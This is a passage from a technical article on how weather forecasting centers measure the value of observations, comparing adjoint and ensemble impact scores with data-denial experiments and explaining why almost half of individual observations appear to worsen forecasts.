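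In another case, the Navy first suspected the instrument, then found problems in its own system. Wind speeds over the ocean from SSMIS, a microwave sensor on US military satellites, helped on average, but each observation had only a third to a half of the impact of one from instruments that also measure wind direction, and the gap was widening. Navy staff assumed the sensors were aging, according to the slides *Revisiting assumptions*.

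To test this, they took winds from ASCAT, a satellite radar that measures speed and direction, and discarded the direction. They assimilated the speeds the same way as those from SSMIS. The average impact was 3.0 per wind speed, compared with 4.9 for each of the two components of the full wind. Since the instrument was the same in both runs, its age couldn't explain the difference.

Part of the loss is unavoidable because a single wind speed can strengthen or weaken the background wind but cannot turn it. In a test near Hurricane Irma in 2017, the background wind was 10.7 meters per second and the observed speed was 12.6. The analysis raised the wind to 12.0 and left its direction unchanged. The staff also found that the software had been comparing satellite winds with model winds without first adjusting the model winds to the standard height of 10 meters, so even a perfect satellite would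 have produced misleading innovations. They concluded that the system's use of wind speeds was "clearly sub-optimal".

Many faults are easier to find without impact scores. Ordinary monitoring, which compares observations with the model's values, caught the Boeing 787s with the reversed latitudes. Ingleby notes that the fault stood out more clearly in the differences from the analysis than in the innovations, which were noisier. A temperature from the wrong hemisphere is usually far enough off to notice without tracing its effect on the forecast. Impact scores exist only for observations that the center assimilates, so they can't reveal a fault in data that quality control has rejected. But the Navy's archive of scores did help uncover some simple errors, such as wrong station elevations and a temporary 30-degree error in wind direction at the balloon station in Lihue, Hawaii.

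### Deleting harmful observations automatically

Removing whatever scores badly is faster than investigating the cause. The Navy tried this in August 2006 with the channels of AIRS, an infrared sounder. After a week-long run, its staff removed the channels that had increased the forecast error, along with all ozone and water vapor channels, and repeated the run. Most of the remaining channels now reduced the error, but some that had reduced it in the first run now increased it, and Baker and Langland could not explain why.

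Hotta, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Proactive QC*, tested a more selective approach. They wanted to prevent dropouts, which are sudden failures of an otherwise good forecasting system. Ordinary quality control rejects observations that differ too much from the background or from their neighbors. If the background itself is wrong, this can exclude accurate readings and let inaccurate ones through. Proactive quality control waits for the next analysis, six hours later, and uses it to judge the earlier observations:

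1. Run the assimilation as usual, then run the next cycle six hours later.
2. Look for regions where the six-hour forecast was unusually poor, both by its own standards and compared with the older 12-hour forecast for the same time.
3. Use the ensemble method to estimate how each observation affected the six-hour forecast in those regions.
4. Select the observations to reject.
5. Repeat the first analysis without them.

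The researchers used a lower-resolution version of the US global forecasting system with 80 ensemble members and data from January and February 2012. They found more than 200 possible regional dropouts. They had enough computing power to study 20 and chose those with the largest estimated gains. For each, they compared four rules for rejecting observations. The table shows the effect on 24-hour forecasts in one of the most successful cases, a dropout over the Russian Arctic on February 6. The local figures are the largest changes in any 10-by-10-degree area, and the average covers everything north of 40°N.

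| What the rule rejected in the region | Observations rejected | Largest local improvement | Largest local deterioration | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every observation of a type that was harmful overall | 5,915 | 39% | 15% | 0.8% |
| Only the harmful observations of those types | 3,326 | 48% | 4% | 2.1% |
| Only those with scores at least one standard deviation worse than the type's average | 616 | 26% | 2% | 1.2% |
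| The worst ones, until the type's total impact was no longer harmful | 415 | 20% | 2% | 0.8% |

The individual scores contained useful information, since rejecting only the harmful observations worked better than rejecting whole types, even though it removed far less data. Satellite winds from the MODIS instrument were the most obviously harmful type before the deletion, but the MODIS winds that remained afterward were the most helpful type.

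Under this second rule, average 24-hour forecasts improved in 18 of the 20 cases, by at most about 2%. Local gains exceeded 30% in seven cases, and MODIS winds were among the rejected data in all seven. In the two failures, errors grew by 0.2% and 0.4%. In one of these, deleting the data improved the six-hour forecast, as expected from the scores, but the benefit almost disappeared after that. The estimated gain was a useful guide to the real improvement. In the 11 cases where the estimate was at least 20%, the real improvement kept growing and reached about 1% globally after five days. In the other nine, the improvement was smaller and forecasts in most regions began to get worse after day four.

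Hotta and colleagues do not claim that the new analyses were closer to the truth. They had picked unusually bad forecasts, and almost any change to the starting state tends to bring such a forecast closer to average, which improves it. Removing an observation can also compensate by chance for an error in the weather model. Nor do they call the rejected observations faulty, since the score applies to the innovation, the difference between the observation and the background, and the error may be in the background.

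By the time the center can repeat the analysis, it already has a newer one, which usually produces a better forecast than the corrected old one. The correction is therefore valuable mainly if it improves the background for later cycles. In *A Proactive Quality Control (PQC) Based on Ensemble Forecast Sensitivity to Observations*, Chen and Kalnay (2019) fed each correction into the next cycle so that the gains could accumulate. *Applications of EFSO for Improving NWP*, a conference abstract, reports that this change improved one-day forecasts by 10–20% and five-day forecasts by about 5%. However, Chen and Kalnay used a coarse version of the US model, and a full operational system may have less room for improvement.

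Groff later separated the forecast errors and innovations into random and systematic parts before deciding what to reject. This gave better results than the ordinary scores for most combinations of errors, but only in the small 40-variable model.

### Do different centers get the same answers?

A score applies to one forecasting system, so centers have compared results to see which hold more widely. In the first large comparison, NASA, the Navy and Environment Canada used the adjoint method on 24-hour forecasts. *The THORPEX observation impact Inter-comparison experiment* (Gelaro, Langland and colleagues, 2011) reports that each main type of observation had a similar global impact in all three systems, although the systems used different models and assimilation methods. Satellite radiances, geostationary satellite winds, balloons and commercial aircraft all produced large benefits. Regional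 results sometimes differed substantially between systems.

The Joint Center for Satellite Data Assimilation, a partnership of US agencies, organized the broader comparison of winter 2014–15, in which adjoint and ensemble values differed. Auligne, Gelaro and colleagues (2017) describe its common settings in *Forecast Sensitivity Observation Impact (FSOI) Inter-comparison Experiment*. Six organizations eventually contributed, each using the observations in its own operational system. They submitted individual scores rather than totals, and the organizers converted the scores to a common format. This mattered because the centers classified their data differently. Some had a single category for aircraft, while others had several. Mahajan and colleagues write that the results confirmed the earlier comparison, and that infrared sounders that measure in very many channels contributed noticeably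 more.

The shares of particular instruments could still differ widely between systems. *Update on JCSDA Impact of Observing Systems Project* compares several months of results from NASA and the Navy. Balloons ranked first in both systems, but the infrared sounder IASI had a share four times as large in NASA's system as in the Navy's. The microwave sensor SSMI/S, which mainly observes the ocean, had a share five times as large in the Navy's system as in NASA's.

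*Satellite-Derived Winds in the U.S. Navy's Global NWP System*, by Pauley, Langland and colleagues, points out, for example, that satellite winds have a greater impact in the Navy's system than in most others. This is probably because the Navy uses more of them. In an experiment described in the JCSDA Quarterly (2012), using the Navy's set of satellite winds, about twice as large as the usual one, nearly doubled the winds' share of the impact from roughly 8% and moved them from fifth place to third. The shares of aircraft, balloons and two leading satellite sounders fell by 10–15%, although those data were unchanged. A ranking of instruments therefore depends partly on how much of each kind of data a center chose to use.

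Disagreement between centers can help locate a fault. Baker and Langland compared the channels of a microwave temperature sounder at four centers and found that channels 8 and 9 made forecasts worse only in the Navy's system. The likely cause was the Navy's use of the data, since the same instruments improved forecasts at the other centers. Baker and Langland suspected that the top of the Navy's model was too low or that its resolution was too coarse near the top of the weather layer. The four sets of results came from different months, which makes small differences hard to interpret, but a change of season would not easily explain harm at only one center.

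The Joint Center has since made these comparisons a long-term project. JCSDA's *Impact of Observing Systems (IOS)* page describes a web application that displays impacts in near real time, along with tools for denial experiments that estimate the effect of losing an instrument or a whole satellite.

### The evidence needed to adopt new data

ECMWF uses impact scores mainly for diagnosis. It relies on addition experiments to decide whether a new type of observation should enter the operational system, and it calculates impact scores for research experiments only when someone asks for them.

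According to Healy and colleagues, convincing evidence that new data improve forecasts would be a statistically significant reduction in five-day forecast errors outside the tropics. The errors are in the predicted height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, usually around 5.5 kilometers, which shows the position of large weather systems. New data seldom pass this test within a reasonable time, so the center often has to judge them by whether they improve shorter forecasts and are consistent with other observations.

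Short-range improvements can be misleading, whether they come from an experiment or impact scores. Healy and colleagues give the example of an instrument that mostly improves the analysis in the calm subtropical regions where air sinks. It might improve the next day's forecasts there, but errors in those regions seem to have little influence on later weather elsewhere, so next week's forecast might not improve at all.

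Removing one remote island's reports changes global forecasts too little for an experiment to detect, so impact scores are often the best numerical evidence available for decisions about a few stations.

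## Do the estimates agree with what happens when data are withheld?

Impact scores and denial experiments usually agree about which kinds of data matter most, especially outside the tropics. But an impact score poorly predicts how much worse forecasts would get without the data. *On methods for assessment of the value of observations* (Hu, Dance and colleagues, 2025) describes denial experiments as a standard for validating faster methods and explains why the results can differ. An impact score assumes that small changes in the starting state have proportional effects, keeps the weights that data have in the full system, and covers one assimilation cycle. A denial experiment uses the full weather model, changes the weights of the remaining data, and accumulates effects over many cycles. The impact scores of two groups of data therefore always add up to the score for both together, but the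 losses from withholding each group may not add up to the loss from withholding both.

The toy atmosphere isolates the effect of the weights. Its true value is 0, the background is 2, and the two instruments read 0.5 and −1. With both instruments, the analysis is 0.5 and its squared error is 0.25. If the center withholds the first instrument, it averages the background and the remaining reading, which again gives 0.5. The error is unchanged, although the adjoint method gave the first instrument a third of the credit. With both instruments, the first reading lowered the estimate by 0.5 and the second lowered it by 1. Without the first, the second instrument's gain rises from 1/3 to 1/2, so its reading lowers the estimate by 1.5, the same total as before.

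Withholding only the second instrument moves the analysis to 1.25 and raises the squared error by 1.31, about half of the 2.5 that the adjoint method attributed to it.

If the center removes both instruments one after the other, the loss from each depends on the order. Removing the first instrument causes no loss, and then removing the second causes a loss of 3.75. In the opposite order, removing the second causes a loss of 1.31, and removing the first adds 2.44. Averaged over both orders, the losses are 1.22 for the first instrument and 2.53 for the second, close to the adjoint scores of 1.25 and 2.5. The scores are therefore a reasonable way to divide the credit between them here, even though they don't predict what happens when only one instrument is removed.

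### NASA's eight denial experiments

Gelaro and Zhu designed experiments to compare the two methods. They ran NASA's GEOS-5 system for July 2005 and January 2006, made a 24-hour forecast from midnight UTC each day, and calculated adjoint impacts with all the data included. Then they repeated both months eight times, withholding a different set of observations each time. Three of these runs left out AMSU-A, a microwave temperature sounder, on one, two and three satellites. The other five left out the infrared sounder AIRS, weather balloons, aircraft reports, satellite winds, and sea-surface winds from the QuikSCAT radar. Each run began several days before the month started, to give the system some time to adjust to the missing data.

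To compare the results, Gelaro and Zhu expressed each as a fraction. For a data type j, these are:

adjoint share = δe(j) / δe

denial effect = [e(without j) − e(all data)] / e(all data)

The adjoint share is the fraction of the improvement from all observations in one cycle that is due to data type j, so the shares add up to 1. The denial effect is the relative increase in the squared error of the 24-hour forecast when j is withheld. Denial effects don't have to add up to 1, because each comes from a separate run.

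Outside the tropics, the two fractions were close for most data types. In the Northern Hemisphere in January, they agreed well for all eight sets. By both methods, balloons mattered most there and AMSU-A mattered most in the Southern Hemisphere in July.

Satellite winds were one exception, with a denial effect considerably larger than their adjoint share in both months. Most of these winds were in the tropics, where moist processes are important, and the adjoint model left those processes out. That could explain at most part of the gap, because within the tropics the adjoint method did not underrate satellite winds compared with other data.

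The other large exception was AMSU-A in the southern winter. The methods gave similar results when one or two of the sounders were missing, but when all three were missing, forecasts deteriorated far more than the adjoint shares suggested. On some days the squared error reached twice that of the full system. AMSU-A data do much to keep the large-scale flow realistic over the southern oceans. Without any of these data, the system drifted into a markedly different state, and a calculation linearized around the full system cannot be expected to be accurate there.

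In the tropics, the denial and adjoint results disagreed on the size of the effects but mostly agreed on the relative importance of the data types. Several denial effects exceeded 50%, but no more than one adjoint share can be that large. After Gelaro and Zhu rescaled both sets of results so that the eight values in each set added up to 1, only QuikSCAT still had a disproportionately large denial effect.

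### How much of the loss comes from the background

Even where the two fractions match, they are fractions of different amounts. In these experiments, the forecast from the background had a squared error about 35% larger than the forecast from the analysis. An adjoint share of 20% is therefore 20% of that 35%, or 7% of the full system's forecast error, whereas a denial effect of 20% is 20% of the full system's forecast error. So when the fractions agree, withholding the data raises the error, in joules per kilogram, by almost three times the reduction that the adjoint method attributes to them.

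Much of this gap arises because a denial experiment also removes earlier observations of the same type, which makes the background worse. An impact score doesn't include what those earlier observations contributed to the background.

To include this effect in the toy atmosphere, suppose the second instrument has been missing for weeks and the background has drifted from 2 to 3. If the center still gives the background and the first instrument equal weight, the analysis is 1.75. Its squared error is 2.81 higher than in the full system, so the loss now exceeds the credit of 2.5.

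To measure the background's contribution, Gelaro and Zhu repeated three experiments, one without balloons, one without satellite winds and one without any AMSU-A data. This time, they produced each midnight analysis from the full system's background, so the data were missing for only one cycle. The losses shrank by two thirds to four fifths, so that share of the original effect of withholding data had come from information accumulated in the background.

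They had hoped this change would bring the denial effects closer to the adjoint shares. It did for satellite winds, but the match became much worse for balloons and AMSU-A. They concluded that the background has a large effect but doesn't consistently explain the differences between the methods.

For balloons, the comparison looks better in joules per kilogram. Their original denial effect was close to their adjoint share, and about a third of that effect remained when only one cycle's data were missing. The adjoint credit is also about a third of the original loss, so it is similar to the loss from one missing cycle. For satellite winds, the loss from one missing cycle was still well above the adjoint credit.

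### How the remaining data compensate

Gelaro and Zhu also calculated adjoint impacts in the denial runs to see how the impacts of the remaining observations changed. Some of the change in their shares is arithmetic, because the remaining shares must still add up to 100%. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the share each type would have had if all the remaining shares had grown in proportion.

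| Period and region | Data withheld | Data examined | Share in full system | Share after withholding | Share from rescaling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, globe | AMSU-A | AIRS | Just over 10% | Almost 20% | About 14% |
| January, globe | AIRS | AMSU-A | 24% | 33% | About 27% |
| July, tropics | AMSU-A | AIRS | 19% | 37% | 23% |
| July, tropics | Satellite winds | Balloons | 28% | 47% | 33% |
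| July, tropics | Balloons | Satellite winds | 15% | Over 30% | 21% |

In every row, the actual rise was well above the rise from rescaling. The data types in each pair partly duplicate each other, so when one is missing, the other has more error left to correct and makes a larger correction. The global share of aircraft reports in January also rose, from 13% to 22%, when balloon data were withheld. AMSU-A was already providing much of the same information as AIRS, and Gelaro and Zhu suggest that this overlap may explain why some centers had seen only small or moderate gains from adding AIRS, despite its large amounts of high-quality data.

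How much AIRS helped also depended on which other data were used. In the tropics in July, its share nearly doubled without AMSU-A, but it became slightly harmful without satellite winds. In January, withholding balloon data turned its moderate benefit into substantial harm.

The likely cause is the way GEOS-5 inferred winds from temperatures. AIRS doesn't measure wind, but when its data changed the temperature, the assimilation adjusted the wind too. It did this using a relationship between wind and pressure that works well at higher latitudes and poorly near the equator. Direct wind measurements seem to have limited the errors in these inferred winds. When too few direct measurements remained, AIRS made the winds worse. Gelaro and Zhu could not explain why AMSU-A didn't have the same problem, so their account is incomplete.

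A forecaster could not have detected this from the full system's score, in which AIRS had 19% of the credit in the tropics and looked like one of the more valuable instruments. The forecaster would have needed a denial run to find the dependence, and would have had to apply the adjoint within that run to find which instrument had become harmful.

### Comparisons at other centers

*Forecast sensitivity to observation (FSO) as a diagnostic tool* (Cardinali, 2009) describes an early comparison at ECMWF. Cardinali calculated adjoint impacts for a month in summer 2006 and about five weeks in winter 2007, then compared them with experiments that ECMWF had already run for the same seasons. The two methods produced similar maps. In summer, for example, both showed that low-level satellite winds made 24-hour forecasts worse over parts of the tropical Atlantic, the Indian Ocean and the western Pacific.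 They agreed less over the South Pacific, where the experiment showed the most harm and the adjoint method showed less.

However, the experiments did not closely match the adjoint calculation. The adjoint impacts came from the full system, but ECMWF had tested satellite winds by adding them to a sparse system with only conventional observations and one AMSU-A instrument. The experiment for radar winds over the sea had the same limitation. Only the radio occultation experiment changed a single data type in the full system. The similar maps are therefore good evidence that the adjoint method can locate a problem, but weak evidence that it estimates the size of an effect correctly.

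Cardinali also checked the numerical accuracy of ECMWF's calculation using an artificial error measure with a known answer. The total was off by about 16%. Results for balloons were nearly exact, but those for satellite radiances and surface pressure were each off by about 18%. Cardinali therefore treated small totals, whether helpful or harmful, as neutral.

The Met Office later made a more complete comparison, reported in *Impact of satellite sounder data on global forecasts* (Candy, Atkinson and colleagues, 2023). It withheld nearly every main type of observation in turn from its global system between August 15 and November 15, 2019. Forecasts worsened most without microwave instruments, balloons or infrared sounders that measure in very many channels, although balloons made up only 0.1% of the soundings, compared with 44.6% for microwave instruments. Impact scores for the same period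 also showed a large benefit from the satellite sounders, but they did not show the strong effect of radio occultation found by withholding it, which a later section discusses.

The Met Office experiments probably understated the losses slightly. Candy and colleagues withheld the data from the main assimilation but not from the ensemble that supports it, so some of the information could still reach the forecasts indirectly. They checked and found that this effect was small.

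In an ECMWF experiment on a much smaller group of data, *Drifting buoys data denial studies and impact of field campaign data* (Lindskog, Lavers and colleagues, 2026) withheld the pressure readings of all drifting buoys from December 2025 through February 2026. Forecasts clearly got worse, as the impact scores suggested they would. The methods also agreed on which hemisphere was more affected. Over three years, the buoys had more impact in the Southern Hemisphere, but in those three months the scores were higher in the north, and withholding the buoys also did more harm there.

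### Why impact scores usually look larger

The effects Gelaro and Zhu measured by withholding data were often as large as the shares estimated by the adjoint method, and sometimes much larger. But *Observation Impact Metrics in NWP* (Eyre, 2021), a theoretical study of numerical weather prediction, reports that in global experiments a data type's impact score usually exceeds the loss from withholding it.

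Part of the apparent contradiction may come from the units. Gelaro and Zhu measured changes in squared error, whereas centers often report denial results as changes in root-mean-square error. A 20% rise in squared error is only a 9.5% rise in its square root. In root-mean-square terms, most of Gelaro and Zhu's denial effects outside the tropics would be roughly half as large as the corresponding adjoint shares.

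Eyre looked for deeper reasons by deriving both measures for an ideal system, in which the assimilation makes correct assumptions about errors, and applying them to a model with two variables. The difference between the methods depended on several properties:

- how much the model mixes information and errors between variables
- how fast forecast errors grow
- whether the model itself has errors
- which variables the available and withheld observations describe
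- whether the data used to check the forecast have errors

Suppose that model errors and checking errors together add 5 to every squared error in the toy atmosphere, whatever the observations. The extra 5 cancels when the center subtracts one forecast's error from the other's, so the second instrument still gets two thirds of the credit. Without the extra error, withholding this instrument made the squared error about six times as large. Now it raises the squared error by only 25%, from 5.25 to 6.56. The denial effect looks much smaller because most of the remaining error doesn't depend on the observations.

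The weather model can also partly make up for missing data on one variable with data on another. If a center loses some temperature data, the model can carry information from wind data into the temperatures over later cycles.

Eyre found that forecasting systems are resilient when the missing data mostly describe well-observed variables, but not when they describe poorly observed ones. Suppose the background and every instrument have an error variance of 1. With ten thermometers, the error variance of the analysis is 1/11, and removing one thermometer raises it only to 1/10. With a single wind sensor, the variance is 1/2, and removing the sensor doubles it to 1. This may partly explain the large denial effects in the tropics, where direct wind measurements are scarce and temperatures are a poor substitute.

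The second part of *Observation impact metrics in NWP* (2024) extends the theory to systems that underestimate an instrument's errors. In these systems, withholding the instrument's data harms the forecast less, even though the instrument's share of the impact is larger.

### Separating real effects from noise

Denial experiments have their own problems, so a disagreement doesn't prove that the impact score is wrong. The most basic problem is that small changes grow chaotically. If a forecast improves after a center withholds an instrument's data, the data may have been harmful, or the improvement may be due to chance.

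Averaging over many forecasts reduces this noise, but only by a factor of the square root of their number. In Healy and colleagues' example, the 0.5% gain from one microwave sounder takes around 500 forecasts to detect, so an effect half as large would take about 2,000. At two forecasts a day, that is nearly three years, during which the observing network and the forecasting system would both change.

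This makes some negative results hard to interpret. Lindskog and colleagues also withheld data from field campaigns, including instruments dropped from aircraft, and found no clear effect on average forecasts. Their experiment covered three months, or about 180 forecasts at two a day. If the noise was similar to that in Healy and colleagues' example, the experiment could not have detected a change of less than about 0.8% at day five. The campaign data could have helped slightly on average, or more in a few storms. Lindskog and colleagues planned to examine individual cases, but noise can make a single case misleading.

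Checking many results at once also risks false positives. A center can compare forecasts for different variables, heights, regions and forecast lengths, which produces thousands of charts. At the usual 95% level, about five in every hundred independent comparisons will look significant by chance even if the change did nothing. Choosing one main measure in advance limits this problem but can miss effects elsewhere.

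### Choosing what to compare with

The measured loss of accuracy also depends on what the center treats as the truth. In one experiment that Healy and colleagues discuss, ECMWF withheld all conventional observations, such as those from balloons, aircraft and surface stations. North of the tropics, the error in 12-hour forecasts of high-altitude winds rose by about 40% when measured against ECMWF's operational analysis, but by only 10% against balloon measurements. For two-day forecasts, the increases were 10% and 5%.

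Checking forecasts against the operational analysis favors those that use the same observations, because the forecasts and the analysis share some errors. Healy and colleagues think this exaggerates the accuracy lost by withholding data for at least the first three days of the forecast. Comparing each run with its own analysis can cause the opposite problem. With fewer observations to correct it, an analysis stays closer to its background, so short forecasts can appear more accurate than they are. Balloons and other instruments provide a more independent check, but they have larger random errors and leave much of the globe uncovered.

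Gelaro and Zhu checked every 24-hour forecast against the full system's analysis, so the effects they measured by withholding data may be too large. The adjoint calculation used the same analysis, but there is no reason to expect this choice to distort both methods equally.

### Why the rest of the system has to be complete

Testing new data in a system with few other observations makes small effects easier to detect, but Healy and colleagues show why it exaggerates how much the data would improve a full system. If the background and every observation have independent errors of the same size, the first observation reduces the analysis error by 29%, while the tenth reduces it by less than 5%.

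The result can have the wrong sign. An instrument with an uncorrected bias might improve a poor analysis but damage a good one. Cloud and rain observations, however, may do badly in a sparse system because its background is too far from the truth for the assimilation to use them properly. Sparse systems can also miss benefits that depend on combining several kinds of data.

Another problem is that researchers often keep settings designed for the full system. With fewer observations, the background has larger errors, but the assimilation still gives it the same weight as before, and so gives the test data too little. One remedy is to start every analysis from the full system's background, as Gelaro and Zhu did in their three additional runs, but this removes the accumulated effect that a normal denial experiment measures.

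The settings matter less when the change is moderate. When ECMWF withheld seven microwave sounders and re-estimated the background errors for the reduced system, the loss was only slightly smaller than with the old settings.

Adding data types one after another is also misleading, because whichever comes first gets credit for information that later ones could also have supplied. Removing them in sequence has the same problem. In the toy atmosphere, the loss from removing the first instrument is either 0 or 2.44, depending on the order. Healy and colleagues consider sequential addition acceptable mainly for interchangeable instruments, when the aim is to learn how quickly the benefit of adding more of them levels off.

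Denial experiments take so much computing that ECMWF usually runs only a few at a time, each withholding a large group of observations. It repeats them as the forecasting system and the available data change, partly to find out where other observations can make up for the missing ones. *A comparison of observing system experiments*, by Bormann, Pinnington and colleagues at ECMWF, compares experiments in the centre's physics-based model with those in a learned one.

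Even a carefully run denial experiment may not show how much a permanent loss of data would reduce forecast accuracy. Gelaro and Zhu left the assumed errors and bias corrections unchanged when they withheld AMSU-A data. A center that lost those sounders for good would probably retune its system for the remaining data and recover some of the lost accuracy.

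## Why do almost half of the observations appear to do harm?

Comparisons with withheld data test the impact scores of whole groups of observations, but the scores of individual observations look much stranger. Ingleby reports that for every type of data at ECMWF, only 50–52% of observations reduce the error of the 24-hour forecast. Marriott and Lorenc found about 51% at the Met Office. By this measure, nearly half of the observations make forecasts worse, yet all the observations together cut the Met Office's 24-hour forecast error by about a quarter.

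A narrow majority of helpful observations can produce a large benefit because there are so many observations. If ten million observations all had effects of the same size and 51% of them helped, the harmful ones would cancel all but 200,000 of the helpful ones.

The share of observations that appear to help is higher if one only checks whether the analysis is closer to the reading than the background was. For January 2024, Ingleby reports 59% for one set of aircraft temperatures, 65–66% for surface pressures and 68–74% for balloon readings. But readings have errors too, so a closer match to them doesn't always make the analysis more accurate.

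### How much random error can explain

A calculation with one unknown number and one observation illustrates the effect of random error alone. Suppose the true value is 0, so the background and the observation equal their errors, b and o. These errors are independent and Gaussian, with mean zero and variances B and R. The center knows both variances and uses the best possible gain, K = B/(B + R).

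The innovation is d = o − b, and the error of the analysis is a = b + Kd. The observation therefore changes the squared error by

a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b) = Kd(2b + Kd)

Since K is positive, the observation helps whenever d and s = 2b + Kd have opposite signs. How often that happens depends on the correlation between them:

- The variance of d is B + R, which equals B/K.
- The covariance of d and s is −2B + K(B + R), which equals −B.
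- The variance of s is 4B − 4KB + KB, which equals B(4 − 3K).
- Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives a correlation of −√(K/(4 − 3K)).

If two Gaussian quantities average zero and have a correlation of −ρ, the chance that their signs differ is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. This gives

chance that the observation helps = 1/2 + arcsin(√(K/(4 − 3K)))/π

| Gain K | Observation's error variance, as a multiple of the background's | Chance that the observation helps |
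|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 64.8% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 55.3% |
| 0.01 | 99 | 51.6% |

In this imaginary system, the instrument is as accurate as the center assumes, the weights are optimal and the center checks the result against the exact truth. Even so, an observation as accurate as the background does harm about 35% of the time, because its random error sometimes pushes the estimate the wrong way or too far. An observation with a gain of 0.01 reduces the squared error by an average of 1% of B, but its effect varies from reading to reading with a standard deviation of about 20% of B.

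The formula doesn't fully explain real scores. It gives values near 50% only for observations that are much less accurate than the background. Having many neighbors also makes an observation's gain small, but it doesn't bring the share of helpful scores close to 50%. If ten thermometers were each as accurate as the background, each would have a gain of only 1/11, yet about 72% of their scores would be helpful. Balloon readings are among the most accurate data available, so their own random errors can't be the main reason that close to 50% of their scores are helpful too.

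### What the weather and the system add

Even a perfect observation can make a forecast worse. Suppose the background estimates two quantities, and any error in the first will double by tomorrow while any error in the second will halve. Today the first estimate is correct and the second is 2 too high. A perfect instrument measures only the sum of the two quantities, so the center learns that its total is 2 too high. It has no reason to think either estimate is more wrong than the other, so it lowers both by 1.

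The errors are now −1 and 1, and the sum of their squares has fallen from 4 to 2, so the analysis is better. But by tomorrow the errors will be −2 and 0.5, and their squares will sum to 4.25. Without the observation, the errors would have been 0 and 1, and their squares would have summed to 1.

Marriott and Lorenc studied this effect and others in a toy model. The table shows how often observations helped and how much they reduced the error on average.

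| What the toy model included | Observations that helped | Average error reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect observations, no complications | 100% | 12.0% |
| Random observation errors | 64% | 6.0% |
| Some errors that double in a day and others that halve | 66% | 11.7% |
| Errors in the analysis used as the truth | 67% | 6.9% |
| All three complications | 58% | 4.3% |
| All three, and wrong assumptions about background errors | 54% | 3.0% |

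The 64% for random observation errors is close to the 64.8% that the formula gives at K = 0.5. This is the right gain to compare against because the average benefit was half that of perfect observations.

In *Forecast sensitivity to observations in the Met Office Global numerical weather prediction*, Lorenc and Marriott (2013) conclude that growing errors, observation errors and errors in the reference contribute about equally to this apparent harm. They suggest that imperfect knowledge of the background's errors also contributes.

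Of these causes, only random observation error is entirely unavoidable. Error growth is a property of the atmosphere, but an assimilation system could in principle concentrate its corrections on the errors that are about to grow. Hotta and colleagues describe methods that do this and make more observations helpful, though at the time researchers had confirmed the advantage only in idealized models. Wrong assumptions about the background are a fault of the assimilation system, and in the toy model they reduced the share of helpful observations by four percentage points.

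Errors in the reference can distort the share of observations that help, but the share can be close to half without them. In *Evaluation of adjoint-based observation impacts as a function of forecast length*, Privé, Errico and colleagues treated a detailed model run as the real atmosphere, simulated observations of it and made forecasts with a later version of the model. They therefore knew the truth exactly, yet only 50–55% of the observations improved the 24-hour forecasts. Model errors were smaller in their experiment than in real forecasting, and they didn't deliberately add observation biases, so real systems have further reasons for a low share.

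For some data types, the share was higher in shorter forecasts, reaching 55–60% for balloon humidity readings at 6 and 12 hours. Hotta and colleagues also found higher shares at shorter ranges. They attribute this to growing errors, which take time to outweigh an initial improvement.

### What one harmful score says about an observation

The sign of a reading's score is weak evidence of whether the instrument is faulty. Suppose every reading has a gain of 0.01, and 1% of readings come from faulty instruments whose typical errors are twice as large as the center assumes. These readings get far too much weight and make the estimate worse on average, but about 48.4% of them still improve it, compared with 51.6% of readings from sound instruments.

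If the center deleted every reading with a harmful score, it would throw away 48% of the sound readings and keep 48% of the faulty ones. The faulty share among the deleted readings would be 1.07%, compared with 1% in the data as a whole, so this rule would be almost the same as deleting readings at random.

Even a large harmful score doesn't prove that an instrument is faulty. Hotta and colleagues point out that a sound observation can get such a score even in a perfect system if it lies in a region where the forecast is very sensitive. In an imperfect system, the cause may also be the weather model, the conversion of model values into instrument readings, the bias correction or the assumed observation errors. Kawasaki and Kotsuki (2026) give the same warning in *Preemptive Ensemble Forecast Sensitivity to Observations*.

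An observation's score also depends on which forecast hour the center checks. Privé and colleagues found that many individual observations switched between helping and harming as the forecast went on. About 30–40% of those that helped the 48-hour forecast most had harmed the 6-hour forecast.

### What averaging recovers

Averaging many scores reduces the noise and leaves the typical effect. If the scores are independent, a 95% interval for the average is

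average ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the scores)/√n

where n is the number of scores. In the example, 100 sound readings change the squared error by an average of −1% of B, give or take 3.9%, which doesn't even establish that they help. With 10,000 readings, the margin shrinks to 0.4%. The same number of faulty readings would give +2%, give or take 0.8%, so the center could easily tell the two groups apart.

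The expected benefit of the sound instruments becomes as large as the margin after about 1,500 independent readings. Counting only the number of helpful scores would take about 3,800 readings, because a count ignores the sizes of the scores. Hotta and colleagues cite 183 independent cases as the number needed to detect the impact of one observation in Lorenc and Marriott's toy model.

Real scores aren't independent. All the observations in a cycle share the same background and the same two forecasts, so an unusual weather situation can affect thousands of scores at once. If the correlation between any two scores were only 0.01, then 1,000 scores from one cycle would carry about as much information as 91 independent ones.

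A safer method is to add up an instrument's scores for each cycle and calculate the interval from the variation between these totals. Weather patterns can last for days, so the totals may need to be combined into longer blocks. Sixty days of data would give 12 five-day blocks. With so few blocks, the multiplier should be about 2.2 instead of 1.96.

Privé and colleagues show 95% intervals for their two-month averages. The intervals were wide for two infrared sounders with small total impacts, particularly in longer forecasts. Hu, Dance and colleagues (2023) explain in *On methods for assessment of the influence and impact of observations* that averages for regional models must cover a longer period to be reliable. A regional model usually covers only one kind of weather at a time, whereas a global model covers many, and the severe storms that matter most are rare.

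Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors. If the reference is biased, more data will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

### Why deleting harmful data can still work

Proactive quality control seems to contradict all this. The method uses the next analysis to find harmful observations, then repeats the earlier analysis without them. Chen and Kalnay (2020), in *Proactive Quality Control*, tested it on about a month of real observations with a low-resolution version of the US global model. In separate runs, they deleted the worst 10%, the worst 30% or all of the harmful observations, which were about half of the data.

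Deleting all of them gave the best forecasts. Over most of the ten-day range, these forecasts took more than 12 hours longer than the originals to reach the same level of error. Chen and Kalnay checked the forecasts against a separate reanalysis based on many more observations, so the improvement wasn't just closer agreement with their own analyses.

They nevertheless find it hard to believe that half of the observations were flawed. Hindsight is one alternative explanation. Suppose that, in the example with a gain of 0.01, the center later learned the truth and removed each reading that had happened to do harm. The average reduction in squared error would rise from 1% of B to nearly 7%, even though no instrument was faulty.

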